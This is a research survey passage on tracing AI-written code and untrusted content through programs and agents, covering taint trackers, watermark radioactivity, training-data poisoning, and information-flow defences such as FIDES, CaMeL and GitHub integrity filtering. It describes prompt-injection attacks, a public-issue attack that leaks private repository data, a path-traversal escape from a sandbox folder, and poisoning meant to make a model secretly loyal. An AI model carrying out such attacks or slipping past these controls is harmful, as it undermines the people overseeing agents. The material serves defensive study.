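Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action. In the other half, a source and a sensitive action may both be present, but they are not connected. NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, with 13 missed cases and 16 false alarms. FIDES had an F1 of 0.522, with 92 missed cases and 106 false alarms.

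| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| copied wording or fragments | 75 | 75 | 51 |
| content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| content carried between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| other real influence | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| no influence, but the same topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| no influence, other cases | 186 | 184 | 89 |

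NeuroTaint's main weakness is distinguishing influence from similarity. It raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action merely shared a topic, but in only two of the other 186 scenarios without influence. A coding assistant normally looks up pages about its task, so shared topics would be common at the online shop. An auditor could use NeuroTaint to find actions worth investigating, but shouldn't treat a match as proof that a page influenced the code. Most of the cases it missed involved repeated rewording, which weakened the match below the threshold.

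The comparison with FIDES needs care because FIDES is designed to block risky actions, not to detect whether content influenced them. Such a system may reasonably stop an agent from sending an email after it has read an untrusted page, even if the page did not influence the email. TaintBench counts that as an error, which explains many of the false alarms but not the 92 missed cases. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the team connected it to them, but without those four its F1 would still be only 0.58. A program that flagged every scenario would score 0.67, so the FIDES result is a poor guide to how the join rule itself would perform.

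The team that built NeuroTaint also wrote the scenarios and decided the correct answers. Two members reviewed every scenario, and the team fixed the answers before comparing the tools, which guards against some bias. But the paper reports a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If those are the scenarios without influence, NeuroTaint's settings depended partly on the correct answers, and its false-alarm count is too low. On two benchmarks from other teams, NeuroTaint had little or no advantage. The two tools scored 0.994 and 0.993 on the standard version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks test for unsafe actions, though, so they don't show which tool traces influence better.

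TaintBench's answer key also describes what should happen in each scenario, regardless of what the agent does. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of cases NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%, partly because the stronger model ignored some of the malicious instructions. The benchmark counted those cases as misses even though there was no influence to find. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete provenance chain, so better evidence may require new tests.

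The audit itself added an average of only 0.25 seconds per run, and each question about an agent's decision used about 457 tokens.

### When AI output becomes training data

Labels are even harder to preserve when a model trains on labelled text. Training slightly adjusts billions of weights in response to each document, and no weight corresponds to a single document. Many labels are lost before training starts. For example, Git notes and commit tags are stored outside the source files, so a dataset built only from those files omits them.

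Applying the join to training data would make the labels useless, because a model trained on the open web has learned from both AI-written and untrusted text, so all its output would be labelled AI-influenced and untrusted. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this by tracking only the documents in the prompt. But a function written from trusted files alone could still contain harmful behaviour that someone had planted in the training data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model itself as untrusted and checking its actions from outside.

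A model trained on watermarked text can pick up a weak form of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 100,000 instructions and answers from another model, varying the share of watermarked text. They used a two-list watermark, and the trained model became somewhat more likely to use the favoured words.

The preference appears only after sequences that were in the watermarked training text, so testing the new model's ordinary writing is a weak way to find it. The researchers fed watermarked text to the model, recorded the word it thought most likely at each position, and counted how many of those words were on the favoured list. They scored each sequence only once and skipped words that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. When 5% of the training text was watermarked, the result was so strong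 that a model that hadn't trained on watermarked text would match it less than once in 100,000 tests. This test requires access to the model's predictions, which outsiders have for open models but not for most commercial ones. For a closed model, an investigator has to generate new text and score that.

Seeded watermarks can also survive. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a larger model's watermarked solutions to maths problems. They detected all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID, the method behind the marks in Gemini's and Claude's text. The watermarks didn't noticeably reduce what the small model learned. But the conditions favoured detection, because all the training solutions in each test had the watermark and the researchers had both the solutions and the model. Finding a few thousand watermarked pages in a commercial model's training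 data would be much harder.

A positive result could also be wrong. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a model with a similar style to the watermarked one may choose favoured words unusually often even if it never trained on that model's text. An investigator can reduce this risk by running the same test on models known not to have seen the text, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) does to set its baseline. Even a correct result gives only one label for the whole model, and can't identify which documents the model learned from or which of its answers they affected.

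A record made before training could be much more specific. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data. It focuses mainly on attackers who plant data to make a model secretly loyal to someone. If that model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. With a complete record, a company could filter out suspicious data before training, or search it later if an audit found something wrong.

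Forethought suggests extra caution with data that models generate partway through training. An attacker with access to the half-trained model might use it to create examples that look harmless but change the model's behaviour. In *subliminal learning*, which the note cites as a possible starting point, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that seems unrelated to it. The company would therefore add such data only after tracking and vetting its provenance. A filter that checks only the examples could miss this kind of attack, so an unexplained origin might be the only warning. A useful record would probably have to identify the version of the model that produced each example, the prompt, and anyone who could have altered the result.

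## Tracing what AI-written code affects when a program runs

Once an AI-written function is part of the shop's software, it affects other data every time it runs, and a label on its text doesn't show which. Suppose the developer asks the assistant for a function that arranges the day's orders for the warehouse:

```
def sort_orders(orders):
    names     = sorted(o.name for o in orders)
    addresses = sorted(o.address for o in orders)
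    return list(zip(names, addresses))
```

The function sorts the names and addresses separately, then pairs them by position, so the name that comes first alphabetically gets the address that comes first, regardless of who lives there. An ordinary taint tracker would not flag this, since every name and address comes from the shop's own trusted database. None of the model's text appears on the parcels either.

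A line-level record answers the question "who wrote this line?" It would correctly show that AI wrote the function and that a person wrote the code that uses it:

```
1  orders  = read_orders()
2  parcels = sort_orders(orders)
3  print_labels(parcels)
4  if len(parcels) > 100:
5      courier = "truck"
6  else:
7      courier = "van"
8  book(courier)
9  send_invoices(orders)
```

Someone investigating a lost parcel also needs to know which outputs depend on the function. The address labels on line 3 do. The booking on line 8 does too, because the shop would book a van instead of a truck if the function lost half the orders. The invoices on line 9 don't, because the function builds new lists and doesn't change `orders`. A perfect method would therefore report lines 3 and 8 but not line 9.

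### Slicing the program

*Program slicing* finds dependencies without running the program. A *forward slice* from a line contains every statement that the line could affect, and a *backward slice* from an operation contains every statement that could affect it. To find a slice, the analyser draws an arrow from each statement that sets a value to each statement that uses that value, and from each condition to the statements it controls, then follows the arrows.

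The arrows lead from line 2 to lines 3 and 4, from line 4 to lines 5 and 7, and from there to line 8. The slice includes both dependent operations, even if the shop has never had more than 100 parcels in a day. An investigator can also work backwards from `print_labels` and compare the resulting slice with the line-level record, which narrows the possible causes to the AI-written lines of `sort_orders`.

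Line 9 stays out of the slice only if the analyser can determine that `sort_orders` doesn't change `orders`. Many sorting functions rearrange the original list. If the analyser can't analyse the function's code, it has to include the invoices to be safe. In a large program, such precautions can add many unaffected lines to the slice.

### Tainting what the function returns

Dynamic taint tracking labels values while the program runs. Here the source is a function, so the tracker taints everything `sort_orders` returns, however trusted its inputs were. The taint reaches `print_labels` on line 3, while `orders` stays clean and line 9 raises no alarm. (If the function changed a shared variable instead of returning a result, the tracker would have to taint that variable too.)

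A tracker that follows only explicit flows misses line 8, because the tainted list only determines which of two words `courier` holds. In *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, Hough and Bell (2021) explain that debugging tools usually accept such misses because the standard rule for branches taints every value the program writes between the point where the paths split and the point where they meet again, and those points can be far apart.

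Hough and Bell give the example of a method that turns plus signs into spaces, so that "Hello+World" becomes "Hello World". Each character starts with its own label. One path through the method ends in an error, so the paths don't meet until the method finishes. Every letter of "World" therefore gets the plus sign's label as well as its own, although the plus sign had no effect on those letters. An earlier debugging tool that followed branches under the same rule marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant to a failure. Hough and Bell's alternative applies each branch's label to less code and limits how far labels spread in loops. It had the best F1 score in 43 of 48 tests, but it still adds some labels wrongly and misses others.

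Recent trackers are very accurate on direct flows. Hough and Bell's *Dynamic Taint Tracking for Modern Java Virtual Machines* reports perfect accuracy on 3,451 synthetic programs. *Mystra* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Shar, a tracker for JavaScript and Python. Shar detected 471 of 493 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and raised no false alarms on 141 packages whose developers had fixed the flaw.

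Two of Shar's 22 misses resembled the courier problem, because tainted data selected where to write a fixed value. Shar can also lose track of data stored in a database. In n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, an attacker can save a malicious form entry that the program later reads back and runs. Shar followed the entry into the database but couldn't connect it to the later read. The shop could lose the taint in the same way if it saved its sorted parcels overnight and printed the labels in the morning.

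### What run-time tracking costs

Slicing doesn't slow the finished program, but dynamic tracking adds work to almost every operation. TaintDroid, a version of Android that Enck and colleagues built in 2010 to follow private data such as a phone's location, slowed a processor-heavy test by only 14%. Trackers that follow individual machine instructions can handle programs in any language but are much slower. *HALF* (2025) reports slowdowns of more than 20 times for one of them, libdft64, on a standard set of test programs. *HALF*'s own design records the program as it runs and does the tracking in a separate container. The tracking adds little to the slowdown caused by recording.

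Trackers built into the software that runs a language are now much faster than those that rewrite the program. On 20 JavaScript packages, Shar took 1.85 times as long as normal execution, while three older rewriting tools took between 29 and 51 times as long. Part of Shar's slowdown comes from running without some of the JavaScript engine's usual optimisations. Shar took 1.44 times as long as an engine restricted in the same way. For Python, *Anota* (2025) measured an average overhead of 10% with every variable tainted.

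These figures come from different programs and machines, so they can't be used to rank the tools. They do suggest that tracking would be practical for the shop's test runs, and perhaps for a small share of its live traffic. But tracking covers only the paths a run takes, so the shop would learn little about booking a truck from tests that never reach 100 parcels.

### Giving the code itself a trust level

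A programming language can also enforce trust levels on code before it runs. Arden, George and colleagues (2012), in *Sharing Mobile Code Securely With Information Flow Control*, built a system called Mobile Fabric for running code from strangers. Each piece of code has a *provider label*, which records how far the user trusts whoever supplied it. One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows why this is necessary:

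```
void initialize_password() {
    password = "init";
}
```

An ordinary label check would accept this method even from an attacker. The method writes a fixed piece of text to a trusted variable, and the check treats fixed text in a program as trusted. Arden and colleagues solve this by treating the code as one more input to everything it computes. In the notation used earlier for Denning's rule, the checker accepts an assignment only if

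label(value) ⊕ label(branch conditions) ⊕ label(provider) → label(variable).

With an untrusted provider, the left side is always untrusted, so the method can't set the password.

In the small shop example, labeling the provider of `sort_orders` as untrusted would make its results untrusted. If printing and booking require trusted input, the checker would correctly reject lines 3 and 8 before the program ran. It would also correctly accept line 9, because the same rule prevents `sort_orders` from changing the trusted `orders`.

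The method would reject a correct sorting function just as readily. To use the function's results, the shop would need trusted code to endorse them, since untrusted code can't endorse its own. Mobile Fabric also labels whole classes, which are groups of related functions, so one AI-written line could lower the trust level of the whole class. The provider is normally whoever published the code, in this case the developer, whom the shop trusts, so the team would have to treat the assistant as a separate provider and use line-level records to decide which classes get its label.

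Mobile Fabric does most of its checking when it loads the code, and some while the program runs, for example when one computer calls a function on another. One test application, which plots a user's friends on a map, took 15.6 seconds to load the first time and 0.03 seconds when the computer already had a checked copy. The bigger drawback is that the whole program has to be written in Fabric, a research language based on Java.

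A later paper from the same university, *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025), lets programmers use labels to specify separately whom a program trusts with secrets and whom it trusts to supply correct data. The shop could then let AI-written code read customers' names without relying on the code's results. The system doesn't label code by provider, so it would need Arden's rule as well.

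### One helper and ten functions

With any of these methods, one widely used function can taint most of a program. Suppose part of the shop's software has ten functions, and the assistant wrote only `clean_text`, which removes stray spaces from names:

```
clean_text       (AI-written)
read_orders      calls clean_text
read_customers   calls clean_text
search_page      calls read_orders, read_customers
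make_labels      calls read_orders, read_customers
make_invoices    calls read_orders, tax_rate
daily_report     calls make_invoices, stock_level
main             calls search_page, make_labels, daily_report
tax_rate
stock_level
```

If a function becomes tainted by using a tainted result, the label spreads from `clean_text` to the two functions that read data. From there it reaches the search page, the address labels and the invoices, then the daily report and `main`. Eight of the ten functions are tainted, including seven that people wrote.

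The other two are safe only if `clean_text` can't interfere with them. In Python, a function can overwrite shared variables and replace other functions, so a cautious analysis that couldn't inspect the code of `clean_text` would mark all ten as tainted.

The shop could instead run `clean_text` as an isolated process that receives one piece of text and returns one, with no access to files, the database or the rest of the program's memory. This protects `tax_rate` and `stock_level`, but the returned text is still tainted. To stop the taint from spreading, the team needs to check the text when it comes back. A few human-written lines could accept it only if it matches the original in everything except spaces.

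| Arrangement | Tainted functions |
|---|---|
| shared process, cautious analysis | 10 of 10 |
| isolated process, result unchecked | 8 of 10 |
| isolated process, result checked | 1 of 10 |

At worst, `clean_text` can now put the wrong spaces in a name or fail to return a result. Passing the check counts as an endorsement, but the names are still influenced by AI, so a provenance record should keep the "AI-influenced" label.

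A similar check would have caught the error in `sort_orders` by testing whether the result contained exactly the same pairs of names and addresses as the original orders. This works because checking a sorted list is easier than sorting it. A function that estimates delivery dates has no such check, so its results would stay tainted until somebody reviewed the function or the dates.

Arden and colleagues doubt that isolation is enough by itself. Programs need to share data, so programmers open channels through the barrier, and the usual permission systems control who may use a channel but not what information passes through it. A check that covers everything a channel can carry is easier to write when the channel is narrow.

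### Model output as a taint source

Some programs call a language model while they run, and each call brings new AI-written text, and sometimes new code, into the program. If the shop added a chat box that turned customers' questions into database queries, the model would write a new query for each customer. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that models may become a new source of untrusted input for familiar sinks, such as database queries and system commands.

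In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a static analyser on this principle. It recognises 97 standard ways to call a model from Python and follows the output to 236 sinks, such as running a command or opening a file. It uses a language model to find calls hidden inside developers' own functions and to discard paths that look harmless.

TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025) introduced AgentFuzz, which tests running agents with generated prompts. It found seven of the 35, mainly because it couldn't analyse most of the projects. He and colleagues then used TaintP2X to scan 4,772 public projects. Its taint analysis flagged 263 paths, of which 168 were false alarms. The language model's review cut these to 114 paths, including 36 false alarms, but also removed some real problems. The paper's headline count is 101 paths in 75 projects, which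 doesn't match the 114. The team reported 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five.

Two of the vulnerabilities show how a check at a boundary can fail. The coding agent gpt-engineer tried to confine a model's edits to the folder `/tmp/repo/` by making every path start with that name. The path `/tmp/repo/../../root/hacked.txt` starts correctly but leads outside the folder, because each `..` moves up one level. An add-on for the image tool ComfyUI ran model-written Python after blocking a list of dangerous commands, but the list omitted one way of writing files. He and colleagues recommend allowing only approved commands or running the code in an isolated process, called a sandbox.

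TaintP2X can't reliably follow code that a program loads or generates while running. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a run-time version that wraps each piece of text in an object carrying its provenance and raises an error if untrusted text reaches a tool. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. TaintP2X also stops tracing at the point where the model's code is run, so it doesn't show what that code changes.

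### The nearest thing to a tracker for AI-written code

No published tracker seems to use the AI-written lines in a repository as its taint source, though one may exist. *AI Code in the Wild* proposed treating such code as a source but did not trace its effects through a running program.

The closest system is HealGuard, described in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). When an error would otherwise crash a program, the program pauses, a model writes code to repair the data in memory, and the program continues. HealGuard is designed to taint every value the repair code computes and every location it changes, then check whether the taint reaches operations that the developers have chosen to protect, such as deleting a file.

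The check has two stages:

1. Before the program resumes, a static analysis looks for a path from the repaired data to a protected operation. If it finds one, HealGuard rejects the repair and raises the original error, although it can't undo changes the repair has already made.
2. If the analysis can't tell, the program continues with a guard at each protected operation. The guard blocks the operation unless it can show that the input is independent of the repair.

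HealGuard doesn't follow branches in general, but developers can protect the condition of any branch that matters. In one case, a repair to the image library Pillow turned on an option to accept incomplete images, which made the program skip some later integrity checks. HealGuard can detect the problem if developers protect the condition that controls those checks. The shop could similarly protect `len(parcels) > 100` on line 4, which would reveal the effect on the courier without tainting everything after every branch.

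Tan and colleagues tested the method on 342 unsafe cases and 342 safe ones:

| Stage | Unsafe cases blocked | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| static analysis | 177 | 12 |
| run-time guard, on the remaining cases | 165 | 222 |
| both | 342 of 342 | 234 of 342 |

HealGuard caught every unsafe case by blocking whatever it couldn't prove independent, so it also blocked many harmless ones. Of the cases it blocked, 59% were unsafe, compared with 50% if it had blocked everything. Tan and colleagues consider this acceptable because a wrongly blocked repair only brings back the original crash. Blocking two-thirds of the harmless operations in a shop that was working normally would be much harder to accept.

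The team built synthetic test cases from templates around 62 real repairs and applied the checks to saved data instead of stopping live programs. They haven't measured how much the full system slows programs down. In a separate analysis of 545 repaired runs that passed their tests, HealGuard flagged 95 because the repair might have affected a protected operation, so passing the tests didn't guarantee that the repair had left those operations alone.

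Much of what a tracker for committed code would need already exists. In tests on real Node.js applications, Zhang and colleagues tainted incoming data with a single call where web requests arrive, without changing the applications' own code. A script could set up a similar call wherever a line-level record shows an AI-written function returning a value. A single "AI" taint would be prone to label creep, but HealGuard's design gives each repair its own label and keeps all the labels when values combine. If the shop labeled each AI-written function this way, the taint on a misaddressed parcel would include the label `sort_orders`, and the investigator could start there.

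## Enforcing trust levels when AI agents read and act

A taint label on a misaddressed parcel helps an investigator only after the mistake. An AI agent can send an email or overwrite a file seconds after reading a malicious web page, so software must check labels before each action to prevent harm. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. AI companies train models to ignore such instructions, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past two such defences, used together, every time. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

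### How FIDES decides whether an agent may act

An agent works in a loop. Software called the *planner* sends the conversation so far to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a request to call a tool. The planner calls the tool, adds the result to the conversation and starts again. FIDES attaches a label to every message and tool result, and a reference monitor checks the labels before each tool call.

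Each label has a trust level and a set of people who may read the content. When content is combined, only people who could read all of it may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco asking about them. The readers of any reply based on both are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

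so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

FIDES has two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and everything passed to the tool, is trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The first policy stops injected instructions from causing actions, and the second limits what they can leak. A system can require each action to satisfy both policies or at least one. If one is enough, the agent can share a secret with someone new, but only when nothing untrusted could have prompted it to. This is called *robust declassification*.

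Under these rules alone, an agent that has read one untrusted email can no longer take consequential actions, as under Biba's low-water mark rule. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the model. If a tool result would lower the conversation's trust level, the planner stores it in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks an agent to read a customer's message and, if it reports a bug, open a ticket with a summary:

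1. The agent calls `read_message(42)`. The planner stores the untrusted message as `#msg`.
2. The main model asks a second, isolated model whether `#msg` reports a bug, and allows only the answers "yes" and "no". The second model has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it act.
3. The main model looks at the answer, which is "yes".
4. It asks the isolated model for a summary, which the planner stores as `#summary`.
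5. It calls `open_ticket(text=#summary)`. The planner inserts the summary and the monitor checks the call.

The "yes" is still untrusted because the customer could have tricked the isolated model into giving it, but a false "yes" can cause only an unnecessary ticket. FIDES records an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text.

The summary is untrusted free text, so the policy as stated would block step 5. Microsoft's experiments used a looser version that checks only the decision to call the tool and lets the summary through. The experiments also left out the restricted answer types, which most of the test tasks didn't need, so the results provide little evidence of how well those types work.

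The main model can also read the whole message if it has to, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

### What explicit secrecy covers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* shows that the labelled planning loop can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Take any run of the agent, and let *g* be the combined effect of its steps on the stored data. If the run started from data d₁, then for every d₂,

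if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

In other words, repeating the same steps with different secrets would produce the same public data, so the agent hasn't copied a secret into a public place, directly or through a chain of tools.

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an agent's choice of steps reveals. Suppose an agent checks a confidential sales figure and looks up a competitor's public prices only if the figure is bad. The lookup contains nothing secret, but anyone who sees it learns something about the figure. Noninterference would rule out this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, but according to the FIDES paper, that would essentially mean banning an agent from writing anything public once it had read anything secret. Explicit secrecy also ignores what an observer could learn from timing, and the analysis treats the model as deterministic, which deployed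 models usually aren't.

### Results on AgentDojo

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. It also has 36 goals for an attacker to pursue through prompt injection. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them.

That zero excludes attacks that changed only the agent's words, such as one that made it recommend a particular destination. FIDES lets these through and labels the text untrusted. This is a large exception for AI-written code and documents, because an attacker may only want to change the words. The team also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone mislabels a source.

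Security came at the cost of completed tasks. These are averages over the four kinds of software, with no attack under way:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| no protection | 84% | 84% |
| labels and policies, no variables | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | 50% | 61% |

Using variables recovered part of the loss, and o1, a reasoning model, used them better. Some of the remaining loss was intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy forbids.

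Both models are now old, but later work on the same benchmark also found that better planning helps. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person for anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals over all completed tasks (19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES). However, it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%).

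Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, the endorsement covers that too.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates instructions from data more strictly. The main model writes its plan as code, and a custom Python interpreter runs it and applies the policies. According to *AgentGuardian* (2026), CaMeL keeps a trusted sequence of steps apart from untrusted content and tracks where data came from. Kolluri and colleagues say a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES agent can choose to read a result and accept the lower trust level. They consider the two systems similar in scope and guarantees, but they didn't test CaMeL. They also say such defences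 can reduce AgentDojo task completion by up to 30%. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a later version, multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass each other trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels.

### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's tools

By 2026 developers could try these labels in ordinary products, mostly as experiments. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for requests and results. Microsoft puts the labels in an existing MCP metadata field, so software that doesn't support them still works.

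GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read and change repositories, can now label its results. It labels files and issues from a public repository "public" and "untrusted", and those from a private one "private" and "trusted". A policy that uses these labels stops a known attack in which someone posts an issue in a public repository asking the agent to copy material there from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, so the policy forbids it to post publicly.

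However, the labels are a poor record of authorship. An unreviewed AI-written function in the shop's private repository would count as trusted, while carefully reviewed code in a public project would not.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that supports the labels. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and so far enforces policies only on some of the tools from GitHub's server.

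Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a fuller version of FIDES with variables and an isolated model. This version is also experimental and works only in Python. Developers can set it to block a forbidden call, ask the user, or only track labels, which helps when testing a configuration. Label creep can still occur. Microsoft acknowledges that if the main model reads an untrusted issue directly, the rest of the run normally stays untrusted.

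By default, the framework labels a tool's output "untrusted" and "public". The "untrusted" label is cautious, but the "public" label is not, because if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads passwords, the confidentiality check will treat the passwords as public.

### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents automatically on a repository, applies trust levels to what an agent reads. The project chooses a minimum level, and a gateway removes anything below it before the agent sees the result. GitHub calls this *integrity filtering*. It resembles Biba's strict integrity rule and uses five levels:

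| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, by any author |
| `approved` | content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | content from people with no history in the project |
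| `blocked` | content from users the project has blocked |

A *pull request* is a proposed change that others can review before merging it. An agent that edits code might need the `merged` trust level, while one that sorts bug reports has to read what outsiders write. By default, public repositories use `approved` and private ones have no filter.

The gateway can adjust the level of each item. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the order:

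1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. Content from trusted users and bots rises to `approved`.
3. So does any item to which a maintainer adds an approval label.
4. So does any item to which a maintainer adds an approving emoji, such as a thumbs-up.
5. A disapproving emoji lowers the item, overriding steps 2 to 4.
6. Content from blocked users is always removed.

GitHub's reference documentation gives a shorter list of rules, and the first one that matches applies. The rules cover blocked users first, then a refusal label that lowers an item to `none`, then trusted users and approval labels. The emoji rules are an optional addition to this list. Both lists give the same result for the rules they share.

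The gateway's reference monitor only compares labels, without interpreting them. A separate GitHub-specific component assigns them. To add another source, such as a company's bug tracker, developers would write a new labelling component and leave the monitor unchanged.

The gateway also logs each item it removes, along with the item's author, the tool that fetched it and the reason for removal. Maintainers can use the log to see whether the filter is too strict. An auditor could use it to show that a particular comment didn't reach the agent through the gateway, which a record of the agent's output couldn't show.

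GitHub Next lists two main limits. The system tracks secrecy but doesn't enforce it yet, so filtering can't stop an agent from leaking one repository's contents into another. And if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything posted from it counts as `approved`. A smaller gap, described in the documentation, is that setup steps that run before the agent get only the basic filter, which ignores the lists of blocked and trusted users.

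### Lost tasks, approval prompts and labelling work

*Flowsh*, the command shell that keeps labels on files, offers the most recent measurements of cost. It holds back a command's changes to files until it has checked their labels, and checks network requests before sending them. Its developers ran 17 office-style tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They compared *Flowsh* with an unrestricted shell that needed approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe:

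| | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted shell, with approvals | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| *Flowsh*, with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |
| *Flowsh*, no approvals allowed | 58.8% | 0 | 61.8% | 0 |

*Flowsh* blocked every attack, even when the test gave the attacker complete control of the model's output after the model read the malicious text. In 21 of the Terminal-Bench runs, the task failed because it needed a program to keep running in the background, which *Flowsh* doesn't allow, rather than because of labels. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

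The approver in these tests never made a mistake, but real users are less careful. *Flowsh* cites a report by Anthropic that people approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests might lead to better decisions, but the paper doesn't test this.

When a call is blocked, *APPA* tries to keep the task going. Its monitor searches a registered list of steps and approvals for a way to make the call acceptable, and any permission it obtains applies only to that call.

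Developers also have to label the tools. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and choose or write a policy. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) reports that one online directory already lists more than 16,000 MCP servers. Ntousakis's system, Samos, needs less work because each tool gets fixed labels for whether it reads and writes confidential data. But a tool that can read both public and private repositories fits neither label, so a developer has to split it in two or make it report which kind it has read. Ntousakis considers manual labelling the system's main limitation.

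### If the model itself is untrusted

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all treat the model as trusted and outside data as untrusted. If the shop's coding assistant had read only trusted project files, FIDES would treat the twelve-line function the assistant wrote as trusted. People who track AI-written code often assume the opposite, that code needs scrutiny because a model wrote it.

FIDES could express this by giving the model a label of its own, much as Mobile Fabric does for whoever supplies a piece of code:

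label(answer) = label(inputs) ⊕ label(model).

If the model is untrusted, every answer it gives is untrusted too, whatever it has read. A request to call a tool is also an answer, so the trusted-action policy would block every consequential action the agent tried to take. Hiding data from the model in variables wouldn't help, because the model would still choose the action. The agent could still read, answer questions, and send information to people already entitled to it, since the permitted-flow policy doesn't depend on trust.

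Kolluri and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how little an agent can do without approval under such restrictions. Their simplest agent, which needed approval for every consequential action, completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals when using o3-mini, compared with 59.1% for Prudentia. With no approvals allowed, *Flowsh* completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

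A system that treats the model as untrusted therefore has to endorse some of its output, or the agent can do very little. A person could approve every action, which in the *Flowsh* tests would have meant roughly seven to ten approvals per task. An automatic check, like the earlier one that allowed `clean_text` to change only spaces, could endorse results that are easy to verify. Or the system could let the agent work freely in a low-trust place and require endorsement only for work that leaves it. The shop's assistant could then edit its own branch without approval, and a colleague would review the result before merging it.

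GitHub Agentic Workflows takes the last approach. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent can't write to the repository directly. Its proposed changes wait in a buffer until it finishes. Fixed checks then limit the kind and number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run, and remove passwords and unwanted links. These checks make it fairly safe to open the pull request, but they don't show that the code is correct.

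A more detailed label could distinguish distrust of the model from distrust of outside data. The FIDES paper mentions that an integrity label can be the set of everyone who could have contributed to some content, with sets combined by union. If the model counted as a contributor, the function's label might be

{developer, assistant, help page}.

A policy could then accept the assistant's work in a test script, require a review of it in payment code, and reject anything the help page had influenced in either. Accepting the assistant would still be an endorsement, but the shop would make it once, in the policy, instead of at every action. Microsoft's experiments used only the two-level version.

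*Flowsh* suggests a narrower precaution against the model's own mistakes. An administrator can remove the exception that lets an agent share secrets when it has read only trusted data. The shell would then catch leaks that the model caused on its own, though it would probably ask for more approvals.

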